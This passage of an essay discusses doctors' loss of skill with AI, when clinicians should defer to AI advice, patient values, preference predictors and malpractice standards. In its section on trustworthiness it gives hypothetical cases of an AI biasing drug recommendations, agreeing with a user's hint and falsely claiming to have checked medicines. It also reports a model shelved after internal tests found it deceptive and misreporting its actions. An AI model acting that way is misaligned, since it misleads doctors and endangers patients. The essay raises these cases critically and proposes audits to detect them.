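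A hospital could do some of this supervision without relying on each doctor's skill. It could count the cancers its software missed, as the MASAI researchers did, to find out whether the software had become less accurate. That would protect later patients, but it would be too late for the woman whose cancer was missed. Doctors can safely lose a skill if the tool or a capable colleague will be available whenever a patient needs one, and if errors will be caught in time some other way. Calculating an insulin dose by hand may meet both conditions, since a second program can check the result, but recognising that a patient looks far sicker than the software estimates does not.

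Doctors may also put the effort they save to good use. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation". An endoscopist who puts less effort into spotting growths might take more care to view the whole bowel. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when AI is absent or misleading. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov point out that current software doesn't warn a doctor who has left part of the bowel unseen. The software can't mark a growth that never appears on the screen, so endoscopists still need the skill of looking thoroughly.

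### Ways to keep the skill

*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals have begun to adopt measures to protect physicians' skills. But the evidence for any particular measure is thin. Mori told Lenharo that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

The simplest proposal is regular practice without AI. Both letters recommend it, and airlines offer a precedent. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite *Flying the needles*, a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann, as evidence that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual flying. Rosenbluth notes that pilots receive special training to maintain their skills despite the use of autopilot.

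The comparison with aviation supports practising for a day when the computers are down, but it is less helpful for catching the AI's errors. When an autopilot disconnects, the pilots know they have to fly, but a doctor gets no signal when an AI confidently calls a cancer harmless. She needs the habit of looking for herself while the AI is running, and working without it may not build that habit.

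In the Polish study, doctors worked without AI in 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies they performed after the software arrived. If AI did make them worse, working without it nearly half the time didn't prevent that. Perhaps working without AI preserves doctors' skill only when they treat it as practice, with someone checking what they missed.

Turning AI off can also harm patients. At the rates in the Norwegian trial, less experienced doctors working without AI would fail to find a sizeable polyp in about one patient in thirteen for whom they would have found one with it. A supervisor watching the screen could catch some of these polyps.

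In a simulation, a doctor can miss a growth in a recorded colonoscopy without harming anyone. Trainers can also include cases in which the AI is wrong, which come up only by chance in real practice. The trials of AI teaching show that people can learn procedures in simulations, but they don't show that occasional sessions preserve an experienced doctor's skill.

Periodic testing would at least reveal a loss of skill. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to audit doctors' performance separately with and without AI, since a good combined result can hide the fact that a doctor contributes nothing. Lenharo describes accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When researchers took it away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

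However, testing an individual doctor on ordinary patients would be slow. By the standard formula, a hospital would need about 820 colonoscopies before and 820 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one. Testing doctors on recorded cases with known answers would be much faster, although they may look harder when they know they are being tested.

During training, teachers can also ask students to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Students then have to do the reasoning they might otherwise never learn, and the teacher can see where it went wrong. The mathematics experiment supports this indirectly. So does *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which people who asked for AI's help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, though they may have been weaker at puzzles to begin with. *Augmentation or erosion?* also favours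 forming hypotheses before consulting the AI, but acknowledges that nobody has shown this improves patients' outcomes.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's doesn't stop people from being misled. The dermatology physicians all did this, yet they still gave up about a third of their right answers when the AI was wrong. A teacher who wants students to learn when to disagree would have to show them the correct answer afterwards and include enough cases in which the AI is wrong.

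## When a clinician should defer to a system that knows more

Some doctors worry that they will come to trust AI over their own eyes. This could happen through habit or pressure, without anyone choosing it. But if a doctor has kept her skills, has time to think, and knows that the system is right more often than she is, it is hard to say why she should believe her own answer over the system's.

Deferring means accepting another's conclusion because they are more reliable, not because one has checked their reasons. Patients are usually right to defer to surgeons, as are family doctors who defer to radiologists about scans they can't read themselves. A doctor could defer to AI about a fact, such as whether a drug would damage a patient's kidneys, and still let the patient decide how much that risk matters.

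### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) describes two views of how to treat an authority, meaning someone or something much better placed than you to find the truth in a particular field. An AI system could be an authority on skin cancer for a family doctor but not for a dermatologist.

On the preemption view, the authority's verdict replaces the doctor's own reasons. She may still remember that the patient looked well, but she shouldn't count that for or against the verdict. On the total evidence view, the verdict is one reason, possibly a very strong one, that she weighs together with everything else she knows.

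The case for preemption rests on track records. Suppose a doctor answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, an AI answers 95% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 cases they disagree 230 times, and the AI is right in 190 of those. If the doctor always follows the AI, she is right in 950 cases. If she instead trusts her own answer in a random half of the disagreements, she is right in only 875.

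However, a less accurate doctor can improve on an AI if she knows when to overrule it, as the earlier arithmetic about review showed. If she discards her own reasons, she can't find any of the 40 cases in which she is right and the AI is wrong.

### A warning about a drug

In a hypothetical case, an AI advises against giving a man metformin, a common diabetes drug that can be dangerous when the kidneys are failing. 95% of such warnings are right. But the doctor has a printout from another hospital, dated yesterday, that the AI may not have seen, and it shows that the man's kidneys have recovered.

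The numbers below show how often a warning is right for patients like him. They also cover a patient's report that he has taken the drug for years without trouble, which is weaker evidence.

| Patients | Warning right | Warning wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Those with a newer test, unseen by the AI, that shows healthy kidneys | 10 | 20 |
| Those who have taken the drug for years without trouble | 95 | 20 |

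On the preemption view, the doctor should accept the warning and withhold the drug. On the total evidence view, she should notice that only 30 of the 1,000 patients resemble this man, and that the warning is right for 10 of those 30. She should therefore prescribe the drug, unless wrongly giving it would do more than twice as much harm as wrongly withholding it.

If her only evidence were the man's report of years without trouble, the warning would still be right for 95 of 115 similar patients, or 83%. Under both views, she should then withhold the drug unless withholding it carried a much greater risk than giving it. She can weigh all the evidence without giving her own as much weight as the AI's.

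The answer also changes if the AI already had the newer test result when it gave its warning. The warning would then reflect that result, so the doctor would be counting the same evidence twice if she used the result to overrule it. If the AI is as reliable for such patients as for others, both views imply that she should withhold the drug. If she can't find out whether the AI had the result, and thinks both possibilities equally likely, the chance that the warning is right is about 64%.

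Usually she can find out, or enter the result and ask again, as Lange suggests. If the AI then withdraws its warning, the disagreement is over, but if it repeats the warning, she has lost her best reason for overruling it.

The total evidence view better explains what the doctor has reason to believe, because it makes no sense to ignore a test result the AI didn't have. But preemption may be the safer rule for a doctor who can't tell strong evidence from weak. Overruling the AI only for newer tests would cut the mistakes in 1,000 warnings from 50 to 40. If she also overruled it whenever a patient reported years without trouble, the total would rise to 115, assuming no patient fitted both descriptions.

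Combining the two opinions by formula doesn't remove the need for judgement. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes one possible method, which in effect averages the two by adding the clinician's probability for each diagnosis to the algorithm's and rescaling the totals. If the AI put the risk of harm from metformin at 95% and the doctor put it at 20%, the result would be 57.5%, whether her doubt came from yesterday's blood test or from a hunch.

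### When to withhold deference

Lange favours a version of the total evidence view in which a doctor defers by default, but withholds or reconsiders her deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which the AI has proved itself.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The doctor has a reason of her own that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

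A supporter of preemption could accept the exceptions for unfamiliar questions and biased systems, since an AI isn't an authority where it is unreliable. So in practice the two views differ mainly over what to do with evidence that a generally reliable AI may have missed, such as the newer kidney test.

Lange thinks preemption is riskier with AI than with human experts. After a long run of successes, a doctor may assume that the AI has already taken into account whatever she knows. If it gives no reasons, she also gives up her own understanding of the case and gets nothing in its place. He adds that AI doesn't hesitate or express doubt as a human expert might, which is true of software that produces only a score. Language models often produce hedged answers but, as Wu and colleagues warn, the hedges aren't a reliable guide to which answers are uncertain.

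He also argues that doctors would keep their skills under his approach, because they would have to stay alert for the exceptions. That seems optimistic, since in the metformin example the doctor has a good reason to overrule the AI in 30 of 1,000 cases. She would defer in the other 970 and so get little practice at reaching a conclusion herself.

### Whether doctors could be obliged to defer

Bjerring and Busch's *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* argues that doctors will have a duty to follow AI that is better than they are. It starts with a general practitioner who is unsure how to interpret an MRI scan. He should adopt the opinion of an expert in such scans, because the expert knows more, is more reliable and makes better predictions. If an AI exceeded the expert in all these respects, the expert would be in the general practitioner's position and should adopt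 the AI's opinion.

The duty to follow the AI holds only when other things are equal. Bjerring and Busch allow that a doctor might be excused because she has practical know-how that nobody can encode in software, or because the patient has a right to refuse AI-assisted care. They do not welcome the duty, and their main point is that a doctor who follows an AI that nobody can understand would find it hard to share the reasoning with her patient.

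The paper's argument for deference depends on the assumption that AI will have more information than even expert doctors. The paper cites a study of eye scans in which an AI made errors in 5.5% of its referral recommendations, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists. But the AI's advantage shrank considerably when the clinicians could also use the patient's history and notes, as they normally would. One of the paper's reviewers suggested that a junior doctor might have a stronger duty to defer than an experienced one, because the junior doctor may have less information.

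This makes the duty plausible for some questions and some doctors, but not for the profession as a whole. A doctor who has only the scan that the AI has read, and reads scans less well than the AI does, has little reason to prefer her own answer, but she may have good reason to if she has just examined the patient.

A duty to defer also demands more than a duty to consult. In *Beyond Automation*, Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) ask when a doctor can reasonably be expected to take an AI's output into account. Their conditions include scientific validation, evidence from comparable patients, training, and a real opportunity to question and override the output. Doctors at two hospitals with the same software could therefore have different obligations if only one hospital had trained its staff to use it.

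### Disagreeing with a system that can't share responsibility

Philosophers call a dispute between two equally competent people a peer disagreement. On one common view, each should become less confident when the other disagrees. Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, apply this idea to a dermatologist and an AI that reach different conclusions about a patient's skin with similar confidence. They say it would seem reasonable for the dermatologist to defer, because the developers probably trained and tested the AI on the opinions of several experts. But they think it is hard to decide how much weight to give the AI's conclusion without knowing how the AI reached it.

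Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, deny that a doctor and an AI can have a peer disagreement. Two doctors can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they agree to gather more evidence. An AI, they argue, doesn't give or respond to reasons in that sense. The doctor therefore can't question its answer as she would a colleague's, but she still needs a justification to dismiss it.

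A proposed "rule of disagreement" lets a doctor go ahead if the AI confirms her diagnosis, but requires her to ask another physician if it contradicts her.

Some writers compare the AI to a colleague with an excellent record who disagrees with a doctor's diagnosis and then dies before he can explain his own. They say the doctor shouldn't be allowed to adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer take responsibility for it. That may be a good reason for the doctor to take responsibility herself, but his death doesn't make his diagnosis any less likely to be right. If he was nearly always right, she would still have good reason to believe him.

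Suppose a doctor who disagrees with the AI consults a second doctor, and the majority view is followed. This rule works best when AI and doctors are about equally good. If each doctor answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and all errors are independent, then with a 90% accurate AI the rule gives the right answer in 92.8% of cases, which is better than the AI alone. With a 99% accurate AI, it gives the right answer in only 95.7% of cases, which is worse than the AI alone, because two doctors can outvote the AI. About a fifth of cases would also still need a second opinion. A hospital might use the rule anyway so that a person can answer for each diagnosis, but not to improve accuracy.

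Language models weaken one of Kempt and Nagel's premises, because they generate reasons and replies to objections. But the reasons a model generates may not be what produced its answer.

In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand object to the rule's other half, which lets a doctor proceed without further justification when the AI agrees with her. They argue that the burden of proof is symmetrical, so agreement needs justification as much as disagreement does. Agreement is reassuring only if the doctor and the AI tend to make different mistakes. If the doctor is 80% accurate, the AI is 95% accurate and their errors are unrelated, only about 1% of the answers they agree on are wrong. But suppose the AI learned from doctors' diagnoses, and of the 50 errors it makes in every 1,000 cases, the doctor makes 40 of the same ones. Then nearly 5% of the answers they agree on are wrong, and under the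 rule nobody would check them again. This also weakens Grote and Berens's reason for deferring, since an AI that learns from several experts can learn their shared mistakes.

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) argues that the debate relies too much on simple cases with one right answer. It describes a hypothetical 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. The AI recommends a full dose of a blood thinner, while the doctor prefers close monitoring without treatment. The patient is worried about bleeding, and the guidelines don't settle which option is better.

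Waiting for another doctor could delay urgent treatment, and that doctor might suggest a third plan. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that the disagreement might instead lead the first doctor to reconsider and choose a short course of the drug. This compromise is sensible when both plans are defensible, but compromises aren't always safer. When the question is whether a patient is having a heart attack, giving half the treatment may be worse than giving all of it or none.

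### Trust when the doctor can't check

A doctor can check a heart tracing herself. But she might understand every sentence of a medical superintelligence's reasoning and still be unable to judge whether the conclusion followed, just as a beginner can follow a chess grandmaster's commentary without knowing whether the move was good.

Tambone and colleagues say that doctors can remain independent of an AI without reconstructing how it works, as long as they can test its output against clinical evidence, what they know about the patient and their own professional judgement. That is good advice while the doctor's judgement is a useful test. Once the AI weighs evidence much better than she does, more of the answers that look wrong to her will be right.

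She could still check whether the AI had the right patient's records, and whether the patient later recovered. For everything in between, she would have to rely on the AI's track record, on trials and on other systems. According to Lange, *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends this sort of trust, which depends on whether an AI's outputs are reliable, not on whether anyone can see how it produces them. Medicine already works this way to some extent. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that patients do better with them.

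A trial of an AI's advice could compare patients whose doctors followed it with patients whose doctors didn't. Neither the doctors nor the researchers would need to understand the advice. But the result would be an average, so a doctor would still have to ask whether her patient resembled those in the trial.

Other AI systems could help her with individual patients if they don't share the first system's faults. If two systems are each wrong for 5% of patients and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong for about 25 patients in 10,000. If half of each system's errors come from a shared cause, such as the same flawed studies in their training data, both are wrong for at least 250. A hospital that wanted an independent second opinion would need to know how the two systems were built, or at least how often they had made the same mistakes.

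When AI systems disagree, a doctor who can't assess their reasoning is like a novice whose two experts contradict each other. *The Deception of Certainty* applies this comparison, which comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, to cases in which an AI contradicts established methods and nobody can validate its result. A novice can still compare the experts' track records and ask whether either has something to gain, and a doctor can do the same with AI systems.

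### Why a good record may not carry over

A track record describes how a particular version of a system did with a particular group of patients. Suppose an AI is right for 97% of patients under 75 and 85% of older patients. At a hospital where one patient in six is older, it is right 95% of the time. At a clinic where half the patients are older, it is right only 91% of the time. A doctor at the clinic who relied on the hospital's figure would trust the AI too much, even though the hospital had measured that figure correctly.

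Kiener (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks*, warns that even the best AI may rely on implicit assumptions that don't fit an individual patient's background. Tambone and colleagues give the example of a child with complex heart disease, for whom an AI predicts a harmful drug reaction. Before relying on the prediction, the doctor needs to know whether anyone has tested the system on comparable children. Good results in adults or healthier children might be only weak evidence that the system is accurate for this child.

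An update can make a model's track record misleading even when the new version is better. Suppose the old model was wrong for 50 patients in every 1,000 and the new one is wrong for 40, but 20 of those 40 are patients the old model got right. A doctor who had learned exactly when to doubt the old model would be unprepared for half of the new model's errors. A model that its developer replaces every few months also never builds up a long track record, whereas a specialist's may go back 20 years. This is a drawback of AI's ability to improve much faster than a human expert, which Lange counts in its favour.

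Rare diseases hardly affect an AI's overall accuracy. If a disease affects one patient in 10,000, a track record covering 100,000 patients includes about ten who have it. Missing all ten would lower the AI's accuracy by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Even if it got all ten right, its true error rate for that disease could still be as high as about one in four. This is a reason to be uncertain about the AI, but the doctor may not know better, since human specialists may also have seen very few such patients.

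For these reasons, Lange thinks that few current systems qualify as authorities. The closest are imaging tools with a narrow purpose, thorough clinical testing and a way for doctors to question odd results. A general chatbot that answers questions from every branch of medicine has no single track record for doctors to rely on. It may be excellent on blood pressure and poor on childhood heart disease, and a figure for its overall accuracy would hide the difference.

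### Accurate but not trustworthy

A system's record of right answers is evidence of its competence. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI*, Goisauf, Cano Abadía and colleagues (2025) draw on the philosopher Annette Baier, who distinguished relying on someone's competence from trusting them, which means depending on their goodwill. Software may have no goodwill to depend on, so Goisauf and colleagues also consider the intentions and conduct of the people who design and manage it.

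A seller could bias a system's recommendations without making them inaccurate. Suppose two blood-pressure drugs work equally well and an AI always recommends the one whose manufacturer pays its developer. An examiner would mark every answer correct, but patients or their insurers would pay more than necessary. Lange suggests that AI may have fewer conflicts of interest than human experts because it faces no social or economic pressure. That may be true of the software, but the company that trains and sells it does face such pressure.

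An AI that tends to agree with its users could also do well on an examination, where nobody tells it what answer they hope for. In the metformin case, the doctor might enter the new kidney test and add, "So it's safe now, isn't it?" If the AI then withdraws its warning, she can't tell whether the test or her question changed its answer. Such a system would be especially dangerous under Kempt and Nagel's rule, because it would tend to confirm the doctor's diagnosis, and no other physician would then see the case. She would learn more by adding the result to the record and asking again in a new conversation, without saying what she thinks.

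A system can also be unreliable about its own limits. Goisauf and colleagues want AI to alert doctors when it can't give an accurate answer for a patient, and to show which groups it is less accurate for. An AI that is right 95% of the time but expresses equal confidence in every answer doesn't help a doctor find the other 5%. It would be worse if it reported checking a patient's other medicines when it hadn't, because the doctor might then skip the check herself. In September 2026, according to the Reuters report in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had or hadn't done. Those tests didn't cover medical advice, so they don't show how often a clinical system would do the same, but an examination that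 marked only final answers could miss the fault.

These faults matter more as AI becomes more competent. A doctor who knows the drugs well can notice that a recommendation is needlessly expensive, or that a claimed check can't have happened. If the AI knows far more than she does, it may be able to give a convincing reason for either drug, and she will have little chance of spotting the bias in a single case. Under Lange's exception for biased systems, she should stop deferring once she has evidence of bias, but somebody else would probably have to find it. A hospital or regulator could check thousands of recommendations to see whether one company's drug appears too often, or give the system the same case twice and change only the manufacturer's name.

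## Who decides what matters to the patient

Even an AI that predicted every outcome perfectly, and whose developer had nothing to gain, couldn't settle every choice of treatment. In a hypothetical case, a 70-year-old woman with advanced cancer must choose between two drugs. The AI correctly predicts that she would live for 30 months on the first drug, but that nerve damage in her hands would leave her needing help to wash and dress. On the second, she would live for 20 months and be able to look after herself.

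If a month of independence is worth 1 to her and a month of needing help is worth *v*, the first drug gives her 30*v* and the second gives her 20. The first is better for her only if *v* is above two thirds.

| Value of a month needing help (*v*) | First drug | Second drug | Better for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | First |
| 0.8 | 24 | 20 | First |
| 0.5 | 15 | 20 | Second |
| 0 | 0 | 20 | Second |

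The AI's predictions are the same in every row. Facts about the drugs still matter, because if the first drug gave her 45 months, it would be better whenever *v* was above 0.44. She can defer to the AI about how many months each drug would give her, but nobody can learn her *v* by studying the drugs.

Very low values of *v* are plausible. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, a review, cites a study in which most seriously ill patients rated needing care from others as the same as death or worse, which would make *v* zero or negative for them. A single number also leaves things out. The woman might accept two years of needing help to see her granddaughter married, or find being helped less humiliating than she had feared.

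### Values hidden in a ranking

Software that ranks treatments has to use some value of *v*, even if nobody chose it. *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes, 2021) revisits a dispute about this between two ethicists, Rosalind McDougall and Ezio Di Nucci. McDougall's example was Watson for Oncology, an IBM system trained by cancer specialists in New York. It sorted treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended), and ranked them by how long patients survived free of disease.

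McDougall argued that the best treatment depends on the patient's values, but that Watson ranked treatments by one fixed value, length of life, without drawing attention to it. Doctors and patients might then assume the top-ranked treatment was the right one. Over decades, medicine had moved away from the idea that the doctor knows best, and she feared software would bring that paternalism back.

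After reading the list, a doctor could still ask the woman what she wants. McDougall thought this came too late, because the patient's goals should shape the ranking and not just her reaction to it. Di Nucci replied that McDougall had confused evidence-based advice with a decision. He is right that they differ, and a list headed "longest survival first" would mislead nobody. But a hurried doctor may accept the top suggestion without much thought, and a patient who wants a treatment marked red has to argue for it. The software could avoid most of these problems by showing "30 months, needing help" and "20 months, independent" and ranking neither until the woman has said what she cares about.

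Doctors' decisions and clinical guidelines reflect values too. The review of very old patients cites a study in which the orders in patients' records matched their stated wishes for end-of-life care only 30.2% of the time. McDougall herself acknowledged that many decisions fall short of the ideal, and thought well-designed AI could help by including patients' values in its calculations.

Software could do this by asking the woman whether she would prefer 30 months needing help or 25 months of independence, then lowering the second number until she found it hard to choose. If she stopped at 18, her *v* would be 18/30, or 0.6, and the second drug would score higher, 20 to 18. Her doctor would see from the narrow margin that a small change of mind could reverse the choice. Software could also ask again next month, which a doctor with a full clinic may not have time to do. But its wording could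 influence her answer, since "needing help" may sound worse than "having your daughter look after you".

### What language models do with a patient's values

Language models can take a patient's values into account when someone supplies them. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Nolan and colleagues, which found that models could make medically reasonable recommendations from simulated notes and profiles of patients' values. But a medically reasonable recommendation may not be the one the patient would choose.

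Models also weigh benefits and harms when nobody has told them how, and instructions may only partly change how they do it. In the *NEJM AI* study of care plans, telling models to save money reduced their extra orders but didn't eliminate them. In the case of the woman who wanted to continue her immune therapy, Wu and colleagues presented the answer that partly followed her wishes as the weaker one. They may have been right about the danger, but a test like this also rewards answers that match the examiners' view of how much risk a patient may accept.

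A language model that is given information about a person may still fail to predict what that person wants. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) examined how well language models predict individuals' answers to surveys and experiments. In all four of its datasets, none of which were about medical choices, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the model's prediction for each person.

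In one of these datasets, a model given no information about the participants explained 0.1% of the variation in how their answers differed from the average. Age, sex and similar details raised this to 2.2%, and a full record of each person's earlier survey answers raised it to 4.4%. Newer models did no better.

People's changing opinions explain only part of this failure. When participants in another dataset answered the same questions about four weeks apart, 61% of the variation in their answers was stable. Most of that stable part was specific to particular questions, much as one patient might dread a feeding tube but not a wheelchair. The model recovered about a tenth of it, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%. If medical choices follow the same pattern, asking the woman about the two drugs will reveal far more about her *v* than giving a model her life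 story.

### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

Sometimes a patient cannot say what they want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped, leaving her brain without oxygen. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on a feeding tube. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted.

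In such cases, doctors usually ask relatives to make a "substituted judgment", the choice the patient would make if she could. Researchers test how well relatives do this by giving patients and relatives the same imaginary scenario. In one scenario from *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, a major stroke has left the patient in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine. The patient says which treatments she would want, and the relative separately guesses her answers.

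Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, pooled 16 such studies with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs. Relatives and other surrogates guessed correctly 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them as surrogates or had already discussed their wishes with them. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, notes that such discussions seem only to make people less likely to admit they don't know. However, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a small study in which surrogates were more accurate after hearing the patient talk about their values with a researcher.

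The ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would survey the public about imaginary scenarios and predict a patient's choice from the answers of similar people. Critics objected that a patient's age and religion are not her reasons for making a choice. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a personalised version, a language model trained further on material from one patient, such as emails, medical records, questionnaires and choices between imaginary treatments. Doctors and relatives could then ask the model what she would want, how certain she would be, and how much say she would want her family to have.

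In April 2026, Earp and colleagues were still working on a prototype. The closest test so far used simpler methods. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss people to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The models were accurate up to 70.6% of the time and did better than the participants' partners.

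That figure means little unless we know how many participants wanted resuscitation. If 65% did, a rule that predicted "yes" for everyone would be right 65% of the time and wrong about every person who wanted to refuse. The comparison with partners is more informative, but it covers only resuscitation, not other decisions a family might face, such as whether to accept a feeding tube or a third operation.

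Earp and colleagues are more optimistic about language models, partly because researchers used two-hour interviews to simulate 1,052 people and reported that the simulations matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own when asked again. If people repeated their answers 80% of the time, the simulations would have matched them about 68% of the time. Ahn and colleagues' results give a further reason for caution, because a model can score well on such measures by predicting the average answer. In both comparisons they made, further training on people's answers left the model worse at predicting question-specific differences. The personalised predictor would learn from one patient's material rather than many people's answers, so this doesn't refute it, but its supporters can't assume that further training will help.

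### Whether a prediction respects the patient

Some critics say software can't respect a patient's wishes because it can't appreciate her reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that these critics hold software to a higher standard than relatives. If a grandson correctly reports that his grandfather refused to be kept alive in a coma, doctors can act on the report even if the grandson never understood why.

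This is a good reply when the grandson is passing on what his grandfather told him, but a predictor often has to infer a wish the patient never expressed. Earp and colleagues suggest that the predictor could cite its evidence, such as an old email in which a man wrote that he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke. The family could then judge whether he meant it or was just upset that day.

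A patient's records may also be misleading about what the patient wants. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out that medical records often contain little about the wishes of marginalised patients. Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust of medicine. A model trained on those orders might mistake a patient's fear of neglect for a wish for every possible treatment.

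Ethicists also disagree about what the predictor should predict. Earp and colleagues agree with Schwan, another ethicist, that it should aim at the treatment most consistent with the patient's values, even where she would have chosen differently. For example, it shouldn't reject a drip just because a fear of needles would have made her refuse one. Setting aside a fear of needles seems humane, but a man might refuse a feeding tube because he dreads depending on others, and it is hard to tell whether that dread is a fear to set aside or one of his deepest values. Whoever designs the predictor would have to decide, which is the kind of hidden judgement that worried McDougall. Aiming at values also makes accuracy harder to test, because researchers can compare a prediction more easily with what people say they would choose than with what their values imply.

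Even a fairly accurate predictor would be of limited help to a divided family. Suppose a relative correctly guesses 68% of a patient's yes-or-no choices, a predictor gets 70% right, and their errors are unrelated. They agree 57% of the time and are right in 83% of those cases, which could reassure a daughter who feels her father's life depends on her guess. When they disagree, the predictor is right only 52% of the time, so the family would still have little idea which to believe. If both tend to guess whatever most people want, they will often make the same errors, and their agreement will be less reassuring.

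Relatives seem willing to use a predictor as long as they control it. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for a patient supported the idea, but a common view was that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made. Some feared that others might use predictors to deny expensive care, which is a reasonable concern if an insurer supplies the software.

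The predictor may be most useful before the patient loses the ability to decide. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion that it could draft an advance directive, a record of the treatments someone would want, for the patient to correct. Decades of campaigns have persuaded too few people to write one, and correcting a draft may be easier than starting from a blank form. The patient would also turn a guess into her own decision, so even someone who believes that only a person can own a decision could accept it. But she might approve a bad draft too quickly, as a tired doctor might.

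### What patients say they want

Patients who can speak for themselves mostly say they want AI to help doctors, not replace them. In *Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* (Karger, 2026), 34 German patients discussed AI that reads scans. They were open to it if it was more accurate than doctors alone and only supported the doctor. They also feared that doctors would trust it too much, and wanted the doctor to reach an independent diagnosis that considered them as individuals. One participant wondered why people demand 98% or 99% accuracy from technology when humans make so many errors.

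*Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design* (Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou, 2023) reports interviews with 17 people in England who were pregnant or had recently given birth. They were asked about AI that would monitor a baby's heartbeat during labour. They too trusted decisions more when a human made the final judgement, and they preferred that public institutions, rather than private companies, develop the AI.

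These small studies can explain people's reasons but can't show how common they are. The West Health-Gallup survey is better for that. Only 9% of the American adults in it would want AI to decide without a doctor's review. But the answer depends heavily on the question. Karger cites a survey about skin cancer in which 94% of patients favoured AI as support for a doctor and 41% favoured it as a stand-alone system, so some must have favoured both. In a survey about mammograms, 71% preferred AI as a second opinion and only 4% accepted AI alone.

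Preferences can also change once people learn more. Earp and colleagues (2024) cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first after learning that relatives often don't know what a patient wants. People who want a doctor to check the AI might change their minds if they learned that the check added errors on a particular task. They might also insist on the check more firmly if they learned how often doctors accept wrong advice.

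People may also choose differently in practice than they say they would, because a hypothetical choice has no consequences. A patient who tells a pollster that she wants a doctor's review may still use software if the doctor has no appointment for three months. Others may say they are happy with AI but want a person when the scan shows a tumour. Karger's participants were also unusually well educated and comfortable with technology, and they met in 2022 and 2023, when few patients had used a chatbot for medical advice. A clinic could learn more by offering patients a real choice, such as software today or a doctor in three weeks, and recording what they choose for different problems. That would show what patients accept when doctors are scarce, but not what they would choose if a doctor were free the same day.

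## Who answers for the decision in law

Some patients will be harmed whether a doctor or software decides, and a court may then have to settle who pays. Under malpractice law, which covers professionals' negligence, a patient who sues a doctor must show that the doctor owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and injured her by doing so. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, defines that standard as the skill and care that a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty would provide in similar circumstances.

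A bad outcome doesn't prove negligence. If the woman with chest pain goes home with a 3% risk of a heart attack and dies that night, the court asks whether a competent doctor could have made the same choice on the same evidence. If a careless doctor sends her home and she is fine, she has no injury to sue over.

### How a new tool becomes the standard

Courts used to judge doctors mainly by custom, so a doctor who did what most colleagues did was safe from a finding of negligence. *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, a 2019 law review article by Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, describes a gradual move away from this rule. By 2009, courts in almost half of American states asked instead what a reasonable doctor would do, which allows them to find a practice negligent even if the whole profession follows it. English courts can also reject an accepted practice. The 1957 *Bolam* case protects a doctor who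 follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, but the 1997 *Bolitho* case adds that the practice must have a logical basis (Berz, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, 2026).

Courts can therefore make a tool compulsory without a legislature voting on it. American courts required X-rays for suspected fractures very soon after the technology appeared. In 1974 the Supreme Court of Washington held that eye doctors should have given a patient under 40 a cheap test for glaucoma, although their profession didn't consider it routine at that age. Courts can also act too early. Initial studies suggested that electronic monitoring of babies' heartbeats would halve deaths during labour, but malpractice verdicts continued after later studies undermined that prediction.

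Froomkin and colleagues expect diagnostic AI to become standard faster than most inventions, because a clinic can send its data to a remote computer without buying an expensive machine or learning a risky new procedure.

### Right or wrong, followed or overridden

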